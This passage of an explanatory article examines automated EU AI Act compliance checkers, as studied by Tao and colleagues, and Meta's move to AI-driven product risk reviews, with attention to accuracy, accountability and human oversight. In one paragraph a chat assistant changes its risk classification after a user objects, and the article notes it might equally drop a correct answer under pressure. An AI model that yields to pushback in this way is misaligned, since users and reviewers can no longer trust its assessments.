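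The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word that expressed doubt or a condition, such as "may" or "if". Some of this caution is justified, because a questionnaire cannot capture everything about a system. But the reports often did not distinguish missing facts from conditions in the law. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, identify the missing fact and explain how the conclusion depends on it. An engineer would then know what to find out.

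The reports also contained few practical instructions. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 did not give one. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty, which is useful to know, but a developer still has to work out how to meet it, much as with the Act itself.

The study does not give an error rate, because the researchers did not establish a correct legal answer for every case. They describe several clear mistakes. One questionnaire classified any system for "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban covers only law enforcement's use of remote identification in public places. To continue, a private company with such a system had to answer, incorrectly, that it used none of the listed practices. Another questionnaire included the right conditions when it asked about the same practice.

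One of the chat assistants wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited when using GPT-4o, but classified it correctly when using GPT-5. This single case is some evidence that newer models help. In another conversation, the assistant changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but the assistant might also abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

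None of the 12 tools explicitly checked whether the user's answers made sense, so an engineer who overlooked the rota planner's reliability score could get the wrong risk level.

Tao and colleagues warn that these tools can create a "false sense of compliance". A team that reads "not high-risk" may never write the documentation or test for bias, and managers may not fund either. Even a correct classification can mislead people if they treat it as a complete assessment. The researchers recommend using the tools for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance.

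These tools also need updating when the law changes. The study itself, from September 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start date for most of the remaining duties, although EU legislators had postponed the high-risk duties in July. The researchers probably wrote that passage before the postponement. A checker that nobody has updated would give companies the same outdated deadline.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

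Large companies are building their own tools. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Staff had previously reviewed almost all new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval.

According to the internal documents the reporters obtained, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would confirm that it had met those requirements before the launch. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, for example if the risks were new or the team asked for advice.

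Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people. They indicated that decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

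Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told the reporters that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable, and thought that a company wanting both speed and quality needs more AI, but that people must still check it.

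In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). The company said that technology could now handle routine work, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. In an internal memo quoted by People Matters, it again promised human judgment for "novel and complex issues".

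In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products described the new system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti wrote that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that AI now fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases the AI does "a first pass" and experts check its accuracy. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

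Earlier warnings would be better than advice that arrives during testing. But Protti gives no figures to support the claim that "the results are clear", and does not say whether experts check every decision or only a sample, or whether they do so before the launch. If software made 20,000 decisions a year and missed a serious risk in 1% of them, 200 products or updates would go ahead with a problem. Human reviewers miss risks too, so the software's error rate needs to be compared with theirs, but Meta's post gives neither. The job cuts show that Meta was confident in the system, but they are not evidence that it was accurate.

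### Who answers for the software's interpretation?

A regulator who finds a violation will hold the company responsible, whatever software it used. Six of the eight questionnaires that Tao and colleagues tested came with a disclaimer, and they note that liability stays with the user. A saved result from a checker is also weak evidence of compliance, because it doesn't show why the company was right to rely on the software's answer.

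Responsibility inside the company is less clear. If a lawyer reads the software's interpretation, compares it with the law and approves it, the lawyer has made the decision, much as with a junior colleague's draft. If an engineer accepts it the night before a release, nobody with legal authority has made that decision. In the process Allyn and Bond describe, the product team confirms that it has met the requirements, so in most cases the people who most want to launch the product also have the final say.

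A chatbot's answer also cannot replace the DPO's advice on a data protection impact assessment. More capable models do not change any of this. If a company switches models and the new one classifies a system differently, as GPT-5 did, somebody also has to decide which of the old model's decisions to reopen. The company can do this only if it recorded, for each result, the model used, the facts the model received and the person who approved the result.

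### Has anyone told the software the facts?

Better models could help considerably with missing facts. A model that reads the rota planner's code could find the reliability score even if the engineer does not realise that it matters, and could repeat the check after every code change.

But code rarely shows why a company collects data or what people do with the results. A model might find a button that lets managers override the rota, but the code would not show that managers never have time to use it. Users can also leave out awkward facts or reword a description until they get the answer they want. Companies may hesitate to give confidential details to an outside tool if they do not know how its provider stores them.

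### Do lawyers and engineers still talk?

Developers who are afraid of bothering a privacy expert could find it easier to ask software. If software answered the routine questions, experts would have more time for difficult ones, as Meta also argues.

However, legal experts learn how a company's systems work partly through routine questions. A lawyer who sees only the cases that software flags as difficult may not hear about a cache that keeps deleted data, because the developer thought it was routine and neither the form nor the model flagged it. Developers who get instant decisions also have less reason to get to know the lawyer they will need for difficult cases. None of these studies measured whether people talked to each other less after their company introduced such a tool.

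A company could reduce this risk by having a lawyer and an engineer regularly review a random sample of the automated decisions together, including ones the software classified as easy. They would find some of its mistakes, and the lawyer would keep learning about ordinary products. The reviews would take a few hours a month, and a company that has just automated its reviews to save time may be reluctant to spend them.
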